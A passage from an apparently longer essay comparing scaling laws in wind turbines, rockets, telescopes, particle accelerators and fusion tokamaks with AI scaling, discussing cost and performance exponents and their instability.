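The mass of wind turbine blades has grown much more slowly than the cube of their length. A 61.5-metre blade that the manufacturer LM made in the 2000s weighed about 17.7 tonnes. Scaled up proportionally to 107 metres, it would weigh about 93 tonnes, but LM's 107-metre blade weighs about 55 tonnes. Between these two blades, mass grew as length to the power of only about 2.05.

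Designers achieved this by using thicker cross-sections near the hub, stiffer materials such as carbon fibre, and control systems that turn the blades to reduce the load in strong winds. Without such changes, the stress from a blade's own weight grows with its length, while the stress from the wind stays about the same if the blade's proportions and tip speed are constant. The stress from weight also reverses direction every time the rotor turns.

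We can use these exponents to separate the effect of more material from that of better design. With a fixed design, power grows as mass to the power 2/3, so doubling the material gives 59% more power. If mass instead grows as blade length to the power 2.05, as it did for these two blades, doubling the material gives about 97% more power. Redesign therefore seems to have turned clearly diminishing returns into nearly proportional ones, though this is a rough estimate from only two blades and leaves out the tower and generator.

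Developers had good reasons to choose larger turbines even when these needed no less material per kilowatt. One large turbine needs fewer foundations, cable connections and maintenance visits than several small ones with the same total power. A taller turbine also reaches faster wind, and the power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed.

### The rocket equation

For rockets, we can derive a logarithmic law exactly. A rocket moves forward by expelling gas backwards. If a rocket of mass m expels a small mass dm at speed v_e, conservation of momentum means that it gains speed

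dv = v_e·dm/m

Adding up these gains as the rocket burns its propellant gives the rocket equation

Δv = v_e·ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the total gain in speed, m₀ is the mass at the start and m₁ is the mass after the burn. It leaves out gravity and air resistance. The ratio m₀/m₁ is called the mass ratio. The table shows the gain for two exhaust speeds. The lower one is typical of good engines that burn kerosene or methane, and the higher one is close to what hydrogen engines achieve.

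| Mass ratio | Propellant as a share of starting mass | Δv at 3.5 km/s | Δv at 4.5 km/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.4 km/s | 3.1 km/s |
| 10 | 90% | 8.1 km/s | 10.4 km/s |
| 20 | 95% | 10.5 km/s | 13.5 km/s |
| 100 | 99% | 16.1 km/s | 20.7 km/s |

At an exhaust speed of 3.5 km/s, each tenfold increase in the mass ratio adds about 8 km/s. The returns diminish because most of the first propellant a rocket burns goes into accelerating the propellant it will burn later. Sam Altman described the same logarithmic returns for AI, but in the rocket's case speed and mass have units and the equation follows from basic physics.

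A rocket built twice as heavy with the same proportions carries twice the payload to the same speed, because its starting and final masses grow together. To make it faster, its builder has to increase the share of propellant, but more propellant needs larger tanks. Suppose the tanks, engines and structure always make up 10% of a fuelled rocket. Even with no payload, its starting mass then can't exceed 10 times its final mass, so it can gain at most 8.1 km/s, however much propellant it carries. This design can't reach low Earth orbit, which takes about 9.4 km/s, including the speed lost to gravity and air resistance.

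Staging solves the problem by dropping empty tanks and engines on the way up. A 100-tonne rocket with a one-tonne payload would gain 7.8 km/s as a single stage. If the same mass is divided into a lower stage of 90 tonnes and an upper stage of 9 tonnes, each burn has a mass ratio of 5.3 and adds 5.8 km/s, for a total of 11.6 km/s. A third stage of 900 tonnes underneath would add another 5.8 km/s. Staging is a change of method that lets the logarithmic law continue, but each tenfold increase in total mass still adds only the same 5.8 km/s.

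A better engine has a different effect because it raises the exhaust speed, which multiplies the logarithm of the mass ratio. Raising the exhaust speed from 3.5 to 4.5 km/s increases the rocket's gain in speed by 29% at every mass ratio. For a rocket with a mass ratio of 10, that adds as much speed as increasing the ratio to 19. Toby Ord argued that better algorithms in AI lower the cost of a given result without making further progress any easier. A better rocket engine does make further progress easier, because every later increase in the mass ratio adds more speed.

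### Size as a source of technical change

Many economics textbooks assume a production process can run at any size with its inputs in the same proportions, so that half the inputs give half the output. Winter (2008), in *Scaling heuristics shape technology! Should economic theory take notice?*, calls this "a bold affront to realism". He argues the assumption distorts the theory of production and cuts it off from some kinds of technological change. The scaling heuristics in his title are rules of thumb that guide engineers towards improvements, such as trying a larger vessel. He wants economists to connect geometrical scaling with technological trajectories, the paths along which a field tends to improve.

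Jeffrey Funk, who writes on the economics of new technologies, uses the term geometric scaling for improvements that come from making things either larger or smaller. Engines, tankers and chemical plants benefit from being larger, while chips and magnetic storage benefit from smaller features. Scaling in Funk's sense therefore need not involve adding a resource.

Basnet and Magee turned the idea into a formula for how quickly a technology improves:

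rate of improvement = K·A/d

K is the rate at which inventors everywhere produce new ideas, which the formula treats as available to all fields. A is the absolute value of the physical exponent that links performance to a dimension of the design. The number d, taken from the model of McNerney and colleagues, measures how connected a design's components are. A high exponent speeds up improvement because each change in size has a larger effect, and a high d slows it down.

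Basnet and Magee estimate that a blast furnace's capacity per unit of cost varies with its dimensions raised to a power of about 1, so increasing the dimensions by 10% raises capacity per unit of cost by about 10%. For computation per second in a given volume of chip, the exponent is −3, so reducing a transistor's dimensions by 10% increases computation by about 37%. The exponent for combustion engines is at most about 1.

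Chips have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines. The exponents account for a factor of about three, so differences in d would have to account for the remaining factor of more than two. Basnet and Magee say that comparing two technologies is not a rigorous test and suggest comparing at least ten. They also cite earlier research on 28 fields, which found no correlation between a field's number of patents and how fast it improved. Patents measure effort imperfectly, but the result gives little support to the idea that more effort alone makes a field improve faster.

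Devendra Sahal put more weight on the difficulties of changing size. Engineers who enlarge or shrink a design run into problems and improve the technology by solving them, which he called "learning by scaling". In their joint report, Cantley and Sahal compare this to how living things change form as they grow. They also cite the economist Bela Gold, who used "size" for simple addition and "scale" for growth that requires a new design.

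The farm tractor is one of their examples. By the 1940s, measures such as fuel efficiency and power per unit of weight had almost stopped improving, partly because manufacturers kept modifying the same basic machine until it became too complicated. The three-point hitch, a new way of attaching ploughs and other implements, then allowed a simpler design, and progress resumed.

Electric power lines had a different problem at almost every increase in voltage. Below 345 kilovolts, lightning determined how much insulation a line needed. At 500 kilovolts, surges from switching the line became more important. At 765 kilovolts the lines became noisy, and at 1,100 kilovolts they induced electric charges in nearby objects. Engineers solved these problems cheaply enough for higher voltages to remain worthwhile, but they could not have learned from measurements on a smaller line which problem came next.

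If Sahal is right, large machines rarely keep a fixed design for long. The AI experiments come closer to a fixed design, because developers can widen a network over a large range and adjust its settings by formula. A network has no physical weight to support, although the computers that train it need more power, cooling and communication as they grow.

### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

In a 2025 article on AI, the mathematician Nathan Garland uses the Tacoma Narrows bridge to warn against assuming that a scaling law will continue. The suspension bridge opened in Washington State in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 65 km/h. An effect that had hardly mattered in earlier bridges had become strong enough to destroy it.

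Engineers had found that long suspension bridges could have lighter and thinner decks than older theories required, because the weight hanging from the cables helped keep the deck steady. The Tacoma Narrows bridge had a main span of 853 metres and deck girders only 2.4 metres deep. Its designers treated the wind as a steady sideways push, which the bridge could withstand. They did not allow for flutter, in which a twisting deck changes the airflow around it so that the wind adds energy to the twisting. The stiffer, heavier decks of earlier bridges had kept this effect small.

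In AI, as in these earlier technologies, tests can confirm a scaling law over one range without revealing an effect that is negligible there. A shortage of new text could be such an effect for language models, because small training runs never use up the supply.

However, the Golden Gate Bridge, which opened in 1937, had a main span 50% longer than that of Tacoma Narrows and is still standing. The Tacoma bridge was unusual mainly in how narrow, light and flexible it was for its length. Its designers had continued a trend towards more slender decks, whereas AI scaling experiments keep the design nearly constant.

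The consequences would also differ. If a large model departs from its scaling law, its loss will probably be somewhat higher than predicted, and its developers can notice this during training. They may waste a great deal of money, but the model won't collapse as the bridge did. This is reassuring only about the loss, not about which abilities the model has.

Suspension bridges also kept growing after the failure. Engineers tested models of the replacement in a wind tunnel and gave it a much deeper, stiffer deck with openings to let the wind through. It opened in 1950. Japan's Akashi Kaikyō Bridge, completed in 1998, has a main span of 1,991 metres, more than twice that of the bridge that fell.

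## Telescopes and particle accelerators: paying for bigger instruments

A larger chemical plant only makes more of the same product, but a larger telescope can show objects too faint for a smaller one, and a more powerful particle accelerator can produce particles that a weaker one cannot. These capabilities can be measured, and astronomers and physicists have published the costs of many of these instruments, so we can estimate how much capability a larger budget buys.

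### What a wider mirror costs

A telescope's main mirror collects light and focuses it onto a detector. The amount of light grows with the mirror's area, so a mirror with twice the diameter gathers four times as much. A wider mirror also shows finer detail, unless the atmosphere blurs the image.

A telescope's cost grows faster than the light it collects, which increases as the square of the mirror's diameter. The astronomer Aden Meinel fitted power laws to telescope costs in the late 1970s, and in 2004 Gerard van Belle did so again with Aden and Marjorie Meinel. For telescopes from before 1980, cost grew as the diameter to the power 2.77, so a mirror twice as wide cost about 6.8 times as much (2^2.77). For later telescopes with a single mirror, the exponent was 2.46, so doubling the diameter multiplied the cost by about 5.5.

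These exponents fit the square-cube law. The mirror's surface grows with the square of its diameter, but the volumes of the dome and the mirror's supporting structure grow roughly with the cube. After 1980, designers made the dome smaller by using more steeply curved mirrors, which focus light over a shorter distance, and compact mounts that need computer control. According to *Genesis of the James Webb Space Telescope Architecture* (2025), the 8- and 10-metre telescopes of the 1990s would have been unaffordable under the old law.

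If the exponent is above 2, telescopes have diminishing returns, because each extra dollar buys less light than the one before. Below 2, each extra dollar buys more, and at exactly 2, a unit of light would cost the same at every telescope size. Researchers have found the exponent hard to determine precisely.

### How fragile the exponents are

Stahl, Prince and colleagues review the history of this exponent in *Preliminary Cost Model for Space Telescopes*. Cost models from the 1960s used 3.0. Meinel found a value close to 2.0 in 1979, then reported 2.5 to 2.75 in later papers, and by about 2000 the accepted figure was 2.7. The figures differ partly because the higher ones include the dome, a distinction that Meinel drew in 1979 but did not repeat later.

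In 2005, NASA researchers reported that the cost of a ground telescope without its dome grew as diameter to the power 1.8. *Update on multi-variable parametric cost models for ground and space telescopes* (Stahl, Henrichs and colleagues, 2012) gives their corrected exponent as 1.4. The original fit had left out the constant in front of the power law, which forced the predicted cost of a one-metre telescope to be one unit of money.

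Dropping the constant factor from the cost law makes the exponent depend on the units, so it can't describe how cost grows with telescope size. Under the corrected law, a telescope with a diameter of D metres costs 2·D^1.4 million dollars, which is about $37 million for an 8-metre telescope. Without the 2, the exponent that gives the same cost is 1.73 with the diameter in metres and 0.54 with it in centimetres.

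Even the corrected figure mixes two effects. Astronomers tend to build the largest telescope they can afford, so the newest telescopes are often the largest, and they also benefit from the latest methods. When Stahl and colleagues included the year of development and the wavelength of light as separate variables, the exponent for diameter rose to about 1.7. The cost of a given telescope meanwhile fell by about 4% a year, or roughly half every 17 years. A fit on diameter alone credits some of that progress to size, much as a comparison of AI models from different years can credit better methods to compute. (Fusion researchers have had similar trouble with unstable exponents.)

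Telescopes of similar size can also differ greatly in cost. *Exploring the trade-space of distributed aperture telescopes for faint-object spectroscopy* (Grosson, Lokhorst and McConnachie, 2026) lists one 8.2-metre unit of the Very Large Telescope in Chile at $499 million in 2025 dollars, and an 8.1-metre Gemini telescope at $202 million. The Hobby-Eberly Telescope and a closely related telescope in South Africa cost five to six times less than others of comparable size, according to *Scenarios of future annual carbon footprints of astronomical research infrastructures* (2024). Their designers saved money by fixing the angle at which each telescope tilts, so a comparison by diameter doesn't show that these two can't point freely around the sky.

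### Segments, arrays and electronic detectors

Single mirrors wider than about eight metres are extremely difficult to make and transport. The first Keck telescope in Hawaii avoided the problem in 1993 by combining 36 hexagonal segments into a 10-metre mirror, with sensors and motors to keep them aligned.

Segments also let manufacturers benefit from repetition. In the NASA model, the cost of a segmented telescope without its dome grows as the number of segments to the power 0.7. If the segments stay the same size, their number grows with the square of the telescope's diameter, so cost grows as

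(D²)^0.7 = D^1.4

This is Wright's law within a single instrument. Each additional segment is cheaper to make, and all of them add to the capability of one telescope, whereas building another aircraft doesn't make the others faster. The evidence is thin, since the model is based on only five segmented or multi-mirror telescopes. But the makers of the James Webb Space Telescope's segments did learn in this way, needing about 16% fewer manufacturing iterations per segment with each doubling of the number completed.

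Van Belle and the Meinels expected segmented telescopes to be cheaper but to keep the exponent of about 2.46. Grosson and colleagues now find exponents of 2.0 ± 0.3 for segmented mirrors and 2.5 ± 0.2 for single ones. The margins of error meet at 2.3, and the segmented figure relies heavily on three unfinished giant telescopes. We can compare the current cost estimates for those three with the 2004 forecast of $1.4 billion for a 30-metre telescope, after adjusting for inflation and scaling by diameter.

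| Telescope | Diameter | Forecast from the 2004 law (2025 dollars) | Current estimate (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant Magellan Telescope | 25.4 m | $1.7 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Thirty Meter Telescope | 30 m | $2.6 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Extremely Large Telescope | 39.5 m | $5.2 billion | $1.6 billion |

The widest of the three telescopes has the lowest cost estimate. A line from the 10.4-metre Gran Telescopio Canarias to the Extremely Large Telescope gives an exponent of 1.65, while a line from the Canarias telescope to the Thirty Meter Telescope gives 2.64. Different accounting may explain part of this gap, but a fit that depends so much on one project is a poor basis for planning the next.

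Astronomers can also point many small telescopes at the same object and add up the images. Grosson and colleagues find an exponent of 1.81 ± 0.1 for such arrays, but only after excluding one unusually cheap design, which left four arrays. They also simulated an array of 500 half-metre telescopes, built from commercial parts for about $60 million, and found that it could match a five-hour observation of a faint galaxy by the Very Large Telescope. The array gathers more light than one of its telescopes but shows no finer detail.

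| Fit | Cost exponent | Cost of doubling the diameter | Light gained by doubling the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mirrors, before 1980 | 2.77 | 6.8× | 1.65× |
| Single mirrors, 1980 to 2004 | 2.46 | 5.5× | 1.76× |
| Segmented mirrors | 2.0 | 4.0× | 2.0× |
| Arrays | 1.81 | 3.5× | 2.15× |
| NASA's corrected fit, without domes | 1.4 | 2.6× | 2.7× |

The light collected therefore grows as cost to a power between about 0.7 and 1.4, much higher than the 0.18 that relates compute to the removable part of a language model's loss. The gap is smaller if we measure sensitivity instead of light. When astronomers look for a faint object against the glow of the night sky, collecting more light also adds noise, so sensitivity grows only as the square root of the light collected. This halves the telescope exponents to between about 0.35 and 0.7.

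Better detectors improved telescopes without any change to the mirror. Photographic plates recorded only a few per cent of the light that reached them, while good electronic detectors record most of it. A rise from 3% to 75% gives 25 times as much usable light. A mirror would have to be five times as wide to give the same increase, and would cost about 52 times as much if cost rises with diameter to the power 2.46. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011) reports that surveys with electronic cameras scan the sky about 100 times faster than earlier ones. Astronomers can't repeat this gain in recorded light, because a detector that already records 75% can improve by at most another third.

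### The Livingston plot

A particle accelerator uses electric fields to speed up charged particles and magnets to steer them. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and some of the collision energy can turn into new particles. Heavier particles take more energy to produce, and repeating collisions that are too weak will never produce them. Physicists measure the energy in electronvolts (eV), and a teraelectronvolt (TeV) is a trillion electronvolts.

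The Livingston plot shows the energy of the leading accelerators against the year they began operating. In *High Energy Colliders*, Palmer and Gallardo trace this energy from about 10^5 eV in 1930 to 10^15 eV in 1988 at the Tevatron, a collider near Chicago, and put the growth at more than 33-fold per decade.

The vertical axis makes progress look faster than it was, because it shows the energy a single beam would need to produce the same collisions by hitting a stationary target. Most of that energy would only carry the debris forwards, so the useful energy grows as the square root of the beam's energy. A 33-fold increase on the plot is therefore a nearly sixfold increase in collision energy. This agrees with King's finding, in *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale*, that the energy reach of colliders grew tenfold every 13 years.

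The curve spans several accelerator designs. *Big and Small* (2010) describes how each technology grew exponentially until it reached a ceiling and another replaced it. The first machines pushed particles through a single high voltage, but sparks limited how high it could go. The cyclotron sent particles through a smaller voltage many times as they spiralled outwards in a magnet, but near the speed of light they fell out of step with the alternating field. The synchrotron solved this by adjusting its fields as the particles gained energy, which also kept them in a narrow ring. Colliders then replaced the stationary target with a second beam.

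The physicist Enrico Fermi presented the exponential trend in 1954 and imagined a ring around the Earth that would have produced collisions of about 3 TeV. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, reaches more than four times that energy in a 27-kilometre tunnel because it uses colliding beams and superconducting magnets.

Palmer and Gallardo divide the rise in accelerator energy from 1930 to the LHC, a factor of 10^12 on the plot, into a factor of 10^6 from greater spending and 10^6 from new ideas. This is an even split on a logarithmic scale, close to mid-range estimates of the split between compute and better methods in AI. However, it is only an accounting exercise, because it assumes that a million times the money would have bought a million times the energy with 1930 technology. Sparks would have stopped such a machine long before it reached that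 energy.

### Why the curve flattened

Growth in the maximum collision energy slowed drastically after the early 1990s, according to *Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017). *The International Linear Collider* (2007) had already concluded that accelerators had "irrevocably fallen off" the earlier growth curve. Around 2000, King calculated that the LHC would need to reach 42 TeV, three times its design energy, in 2005 to stay on the curve. He also sketched a scenario in which a proton collider of 200 to 400 TeV would start between 2014 and 2018, but nobody has built one. His formula gives about 1,700 TeV for 2026, while the LHC's record is 13.6 TeV.

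For electrons, the obstacle is synchrotron radiation, the energy that charged particles lose when magnets bend their path. The loss per turn is proportional to

E⁴/(R·m⁴)

where E is the particle's energy, R is the radius of the ring and m is the particle's mass. Doubling the energy in the same ring multiplies the loss by 16. The cheapest compromise is to enlarge the ring with the square of the energy, so energy grows only as the square root of size. LEP, the electron collider that used the LHC's tunnel before it, reached about 0.2 TeV with a circumference of 27 kilometres. By this rule, 0.5 TeV would take about 170 kilometres.

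Protons are about 1,800 times as heavy as electrons and radiate far less at the same energy, so the strength of the bending magnets limits their energy. The LHC's niobium-titanium superconducting wire becomes impractical above about 9 tesla (the unit of magnetic field), and the LHC already runs close to that. Stronger fields need brittle, more expensive materials, and the mechanical stress inside a magnet grows with the square of the field.

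A more energetic collider also needs a higher collision rate, because the chance that two particles interact in an interesting way falls roughly with the square of the energy. The rate has to rise by the same factor to yield as many useful events. Budgets also became hard to defend, and in 1993 the US Congress cancelled the 40 TeV Superconducting Super Collider, by then an $11.8 billion project.

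### Energy, length and money

Palmer and Gallardo compared colliders by tunnel length in *Future Colliders* (1996). For machines that collide protons or antiprotons, effective energy rose as length to the power 1.3. They used effective energy because a proton's energy is shared among the smaller particles inside it, so a typical useful collision involves only about a tenth of the total. Their measure also rises somewhat with the collision rate.

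With identical magnets, doubling a ring's length doubles the proton energy it can hold, so energy rises with length with an exponent of 1. Palmer and Gallardo attribute the steeper slope to magnets that became stronger as the machines grew. CERN's first proton collider, the ISR, had conventional magnets below 2 tesla, while the LHC's design called for about 8.5 tesla. The LHC's tunnel is 28 times as long as the ISR's. Its effective energy is about 75 times as high, an exponent of 1.3, and its full collision energy is 233 times as high, an exponent of 1.6. Length alone would have raised the collision energy only 28-fold, so stronger, more tightly packed magnets account for the remaining factor of about eight.

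Costs in the same study rose as length to the power 0.85. Together, the two exponents suggest that effective energy grew as cost to the power 1.5. But this describes successive generations of technology, and a laboratory that doubled its budget for an existing design would have gained less.

Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, tried to separate the technology from the size. His formula for the total cost, in billions of 2014 dollars, is

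cost = 2·√(L/10 km) + β·√(E/1 TeV) + 2·√(P/100 MW)

where L is the total length of the tunnels, E is the collision energy and P is the electric power the site needs. The coefficient β depends on the technology. It is 1 for ordinary magnets, 2 for superconducting magnets, 8 for ordinary accelerating cavities (the chambers whose electric fields push the particles) and 10 for superconducting ones. For a 100 TeV proton collider with a 100-kilometre tunnel and 400 megawatts of power, the three terms are 6.3, 20 and 4, or $30.3 billion in total.

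Shiltsev fitted the formula to 17 machines and found that it matched their costs to within about 30%. *Electron Lenses, Tevatron and Selected Topics in Accelerators* (Shiltsev, 2019) reports that physicists then used it for rough estimates in the American and European planning discussions of 2013 to 2019.

If a laboratory quadruples an accelerator's length, energy and power, the formula predicts that the cost will only double. Energy would then grow as the square of the budget, a far better return than any telescope gives. That is probably too optimistic. The best fit for the power term had an exponent of 1.0 ± 0.2, which Shiltsev replaced with a square root for simplicity. He also notes that every accelerator has large costs for management, research and design before it accelerates anything. These costs make small machines expensive for their energy, so total cost rises more slowly with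 size, but they don't make the next kilometre of tunnel cheaper. Only seven of the 17 machines existed or were under construction in 2014, so much of the data consists of other people's estimates.

### A test on CERN's next collider

CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider would first collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, in a stage called FCC-ee. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025) explains that a proton collider would later reuse the 90.7-kilometre tunnel. FCC-ee was not among Shiltsev's 17 machines, so it is a fair test of his formula. The table compares the formula's estimate, based on the current tunnel length, with the costs in *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (2025), converted from Swiss francs and adjusted for inflation.

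| Part of FCC-ee | Shiltsev's formula (billions of 2014 dollars) | 2025 estimate (billions of 2014 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnels and buildings | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Accelerators | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Power and technical infrastructure | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Total, without experiments | 10.8 | 11.8 |

The totals are surprisingly close, but they cover different costs. Shiltsev's formula follows American practice and includes staff, research and a reserve for overruns. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) leaves out personnel costs. Shiltsev estimates that American accounting usually gives totals 2.0 to 2.5 times as high as European accounting. Adjusting for this would raise the 2025 estimate to roughly $24 billion to $29 billion. The formula's figure would then be too low by more than half, well outside its 30% margin.

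In 2014 the formula seemed to agree with an early estimate of 5.5 to 7.5 billion francs for a similar machine. The estimate for FCC-ee is now about 14 billion. The formula may have matched planners' early estimates better than what such a machine costs once engineers have worked out the details.

Shiltsev also asked what it would take to reach 100 TeV for $10 billion, about the most he thought the world's particle physicists could afford. With a 10-kilometre tunnel and 100 megawatts of power, the coefficient β would have to fall to 0.6. Methods that could reach that energy in so short a tunnel, such as acceleration by plasma waves, had values of β at least 30 to 100 times too high.

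### Whether more capability brought more discovery

King argues that the exponential growth in collider energy brought only linear progress in physics. The masses of the known elementary particles are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in energy brings about as many new particles within reach as the last. If he is right, discovery grows only with the logarithm of energy, even where more money buys much more energy.

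Experience since then has been less regular. The LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012, which completed the Standard Model, the main theory of elementary particles. It has found no other elementary particle, although it can search for particles many times heavier than the Higgs. Its collision energy and data both grew much as planned after 2012. But the number of particles to be found at those energies depends on nature, and physicists could not have predicted it from a curve of accelerator performance.

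Nobel Prizes are another rough measure of discovery. Shiltsev (2015), in *Crystal Ball*, cites an estimate that accelerator science has contributed to Nobel Prize-winning physics every 2.9 years on average since 1938. Accelerator energy grew many thousandfold over the same period. But only one physics prize is awarded each year, so the number of prizes could not have tracked exponential growth in discoveries, and the steady rate shows little about how many there were.

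King makes a better case for energy with a thought experiment. If physicists in 1950 had suddenly received the Tevatron and LEP, he thinks they would quickly have worked out nearly all of the Standard Model without the machines built in the intervening decades. The likely exception was CP violation, a small difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter, which those two colliders were badly suited to study. Physicists later built electron colliders with much lower energies than LEP's but very high collision rates to study such rare effects.

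For telescopes, the number of objects within reach can grow faster than sensitivity. If similar galaxies are spread evenly through space, a telescope that can detect objects half as bright reaches 1.4 times as far and finds about 2.8 times as many. Most of the additional objects will be of known types. Modest telescopes using new methods have often made new kinds of discovery. In 1995, when the 10-metre Keck was already operating, astronomers used a 1.9-metre telescope in France and a very precise spectrograph to find the first planet around another Sun-like star. NASA's Kepler space telescope, with an aperture of just under a metre, later found more than 2,600 planets by watching the same stars for years and recording when they dimmed.

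## Fusion reactors: a fitted power law used to design the next machine

Fusion researchers have used a scaling law much as AI developers have. They measured how well existing machines hold their heat, fitted a power law to the results, and extrapolated it to ITER, a much larger machine that an international partnership is building in southern France. Researchers have been revising this forecast for nearly three decades but cannot yet check it, because ITER will not run on its full fuel mixture until 2039.

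### Why a reactor has to hold its heat

Most planned fusion reactors would release energy by joining the nuclei of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so they fuse often enough only above about 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. In a tokamak, the most developed type of fusion machine, magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the walls of a doughnut-shaped chamber.

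The plasma constantly loses heat. Its energy confinement time is the energy it stores divided by the power it loses, so a plasma that stores 300 megajoules and loses 100 megawatts has a confinement time of 3 seconds. The plasma can last much longer than that if something keeps heating it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks* that density, temperature and confinement time together determine whether a plasma can come close to keeping itself hot. Designers can often choose the density and temperature within known limits, but the confinement time of a new machine is much harder to predict.

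The usual measure of success is Q, the fusion power divided by the power used to heat the plasma. A Q above 1 counts as net energy, although a power station would need a much higher value to run its own equipment and still have electricity to sell. *Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation* (Butt, Verdoolaege and colleagues, 2026) gives the tokamak record as 0.67, set by the European machine JET in the 1990s. ITER's designers aim for a Q of 10, with 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating.

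### Why theory could not supply the number

Much of the heat escapes through turbulence, and physicists have long disagreed about how this turbulence changes with machine size. Murari and colleagues describe two extreme assumptions in *A new approach to the formulation and validation of scaling expressions* (2015). In one, the turbulence consists of small eddies whose size depends on the plasma's own properties. In the other, the eddies grow with the machine, so a larger machine is less of an improvement.

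Neither theory was complete enough to calculate the confinement times of existing tokamaks from basic physics. Even a complete theory would have been hard to turn into one number for a whole plasma. In 2026, Butt and colleagues still described this as an unresolved problem.

Simulations based on theory are now about as accurate as the fitted law on existing machines. *Elevating zero dimensional global scaling predictions to self-consistent theory-based simulations* (2023) tested one on 600 plasmas from seven tokamaks. The simulation's average error was 19%, compared with 22% for the standard power law.

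### The 1998 law

Research groups had been collecting their measurements in a shared database since 1989. In 1998 they used it to fit a law with the unwieldy name IPB98(y,2). It applies to H-mode, a state in which the edge of the plasma insulates the hot centre unusually well. The law is

τ = 0.0562 · I^0.93 · B^0.15 · n^0.41 · P^−0.69 · R^1.97 · κ^0.78 · ε^0.58 · M^0.19

where τ is the confinement time in seconds. The table explains the other variables, using the exponents and planned ITER values given by Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues, in *First analysis of the updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database*.

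| Variable | Meaning | ITER value | Effect on τ of doubling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Electric current in the plasma | 15 million amperes | 1.91× |
| B | Strength of the main magnetic field | 5.3 tesla | 1.11× |
| n | Density of electrons | 10.3 × 10^19 per cubic metre | 1.33× |
| P | Power lost from the plasma as heat | 87 megawatts | 0.62× |
| R | Major radius, from the centre of the doughnut's hole to the middle of the plasma | 6.2 metres | 3.92× |
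| κ | Elongation, the height of the plasma's cross-section divided by its width | 1.7 | 1.72× |
| ε | Half the plasma's width divided by R | 0.32 | 1.49× |
| M | Average atomic mass of the fuel | 2.5 | 1.14× |

Multiplying these terms together for ITER gives a confinement time of 3.62 seconds.

Size has the largest exponent, 1.97. If a tokamak is twice as large in every dimension and nothing else changes, its plasma holds heat 3.92 times as long (2^1.97). The plasma also has eight times the volume, so confinement time grows as volume to the power 0.66.

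In practice, a tokamak twice as large can also carry about twice the current at the same magnetic field and with the same margin of stability. The law then predicts a confinement time about 7.5 times as long if the heating power stays the same.

Heating has strongly diminishing returns. In a steady plasma, the power going in equals the power lost, so the stored energy is P times τ and grows only as P^0.31. Doubling the heating raises the stored energy by 24%, which is why designers have relied so heavily on larger machines and stronger currents.

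### More data and a weaker effect of size

Most of the early measurements came from tokamaks with carbon walls. JET and ASDEX Upgrade, a German tokamak, later switched to metal walls, which are closer to what a reactor would use. Verdoolaege and colleagues added 627 measurements from JET and 825 from ASDEX Upgrade to the database. When they refitted the law to the database's standard subset with three statistical methods, they got size exponents of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 and forecasts for ITER of 2.7 to 2.9 seconds.

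In 2021, *The updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database* revised the law more fully, using data maintained by the International Tokamak Physics Activity (ITPA). The main new law has a size exponent of 1.71 ± 0.32 and predicts a confinement time of 3.07 ± 0.46 seconds for ITER, about 15% less than the 1998 law. A variant fitted only to plasmas similar to ITER's has a size exponent of 1.19 ± 0.27. Doubling a tokamak's size multiplies its confinement time by about 3.3 under the main law, but only by about 2.3 under the variant.

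The old exponent of 1.97 is within the margin of error for 1.71 but far outside the margin for 1.19. As with telescope costs, the exponent depends heavily on which machines and variables are included in the fit.

A small error in the law becomes a large error in Q, as a rough calculation for the 15% lower forecast shows. Suppose ITER's operators want to keep the same plasma, with the same stored energy and 500 megawatts of fusion power. If confinement is 15% worse, they have to supply more heat, which worsens confinement further. With the 1998 exponent for heating, the heat lost rises from 87 to about 148 megawatts. The operators must supply the extra 61 megawatts, so the external heating rises from 50 to 111 megawatts and Q falls from 10 to about 4.5. They could probably find a better compromise by changing the plasma.

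### Hall and colleagues: two groups of plasmas

In *Confinement scaling with machine size in the updated ITPA global H-mode energy confinement database*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether all the new measurements had weakened the effect of size, or only some of them. They removed unusually compact "spherical" tokamaks from the 1998, 2004 and 2020 versions of the database and fitted the same formula to each. The size exponent fell from 1.7 to 1.4 and then to 1.3, so the weakening had begun well before the 2021 revision.

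One possible explanation was that the variables were correlated. Larger tokamaks usually carry larger currents, so it is hard to separate the effects of size and current in a fit. Hall and colleagues found that this correlation made the exponents less stable but could not explain the whole decline.

Hall and colleagues then looked for the measurements that had lowered the exponent. They added the new measurements to the older data one at a time, in many orders, and refitted the law after each addition. In each sequence, they marked the points that had brought the exponent to its lowest value. They averaged over many sequences to give each point a probability of belonging to the influential set. They then used these probabilities to draw candidate sets, and kept those that lowered the exponent the most with the fewest points.

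By itself, this procedure would prove little. Anyone who selects data for lowering an exponent will end up with a set that has a low exponent. Hall and colleagues therefore trained a program to recognise the influential plasmas from their physical properties. They did this separately for the measurements added between 1998 and 2004 and for those added later. Both times, the same four properties worked best:

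- the plasma's pressure relative to the magnetic field and current;
- how often its particles collide;
- how tightly the magnetic field lines twist around the doughnut;
- the width of the particles' spiral paths compared with the size of the machine.

The two sets of added measurements do not overlap, so this agreement is the best evidence that the groups differ physically. The influential plasmas form two clusters, one with low pressure and fairly frequent collisions and the other with high pressure and rare collisions. Most of the remaining plasmas lie between them.

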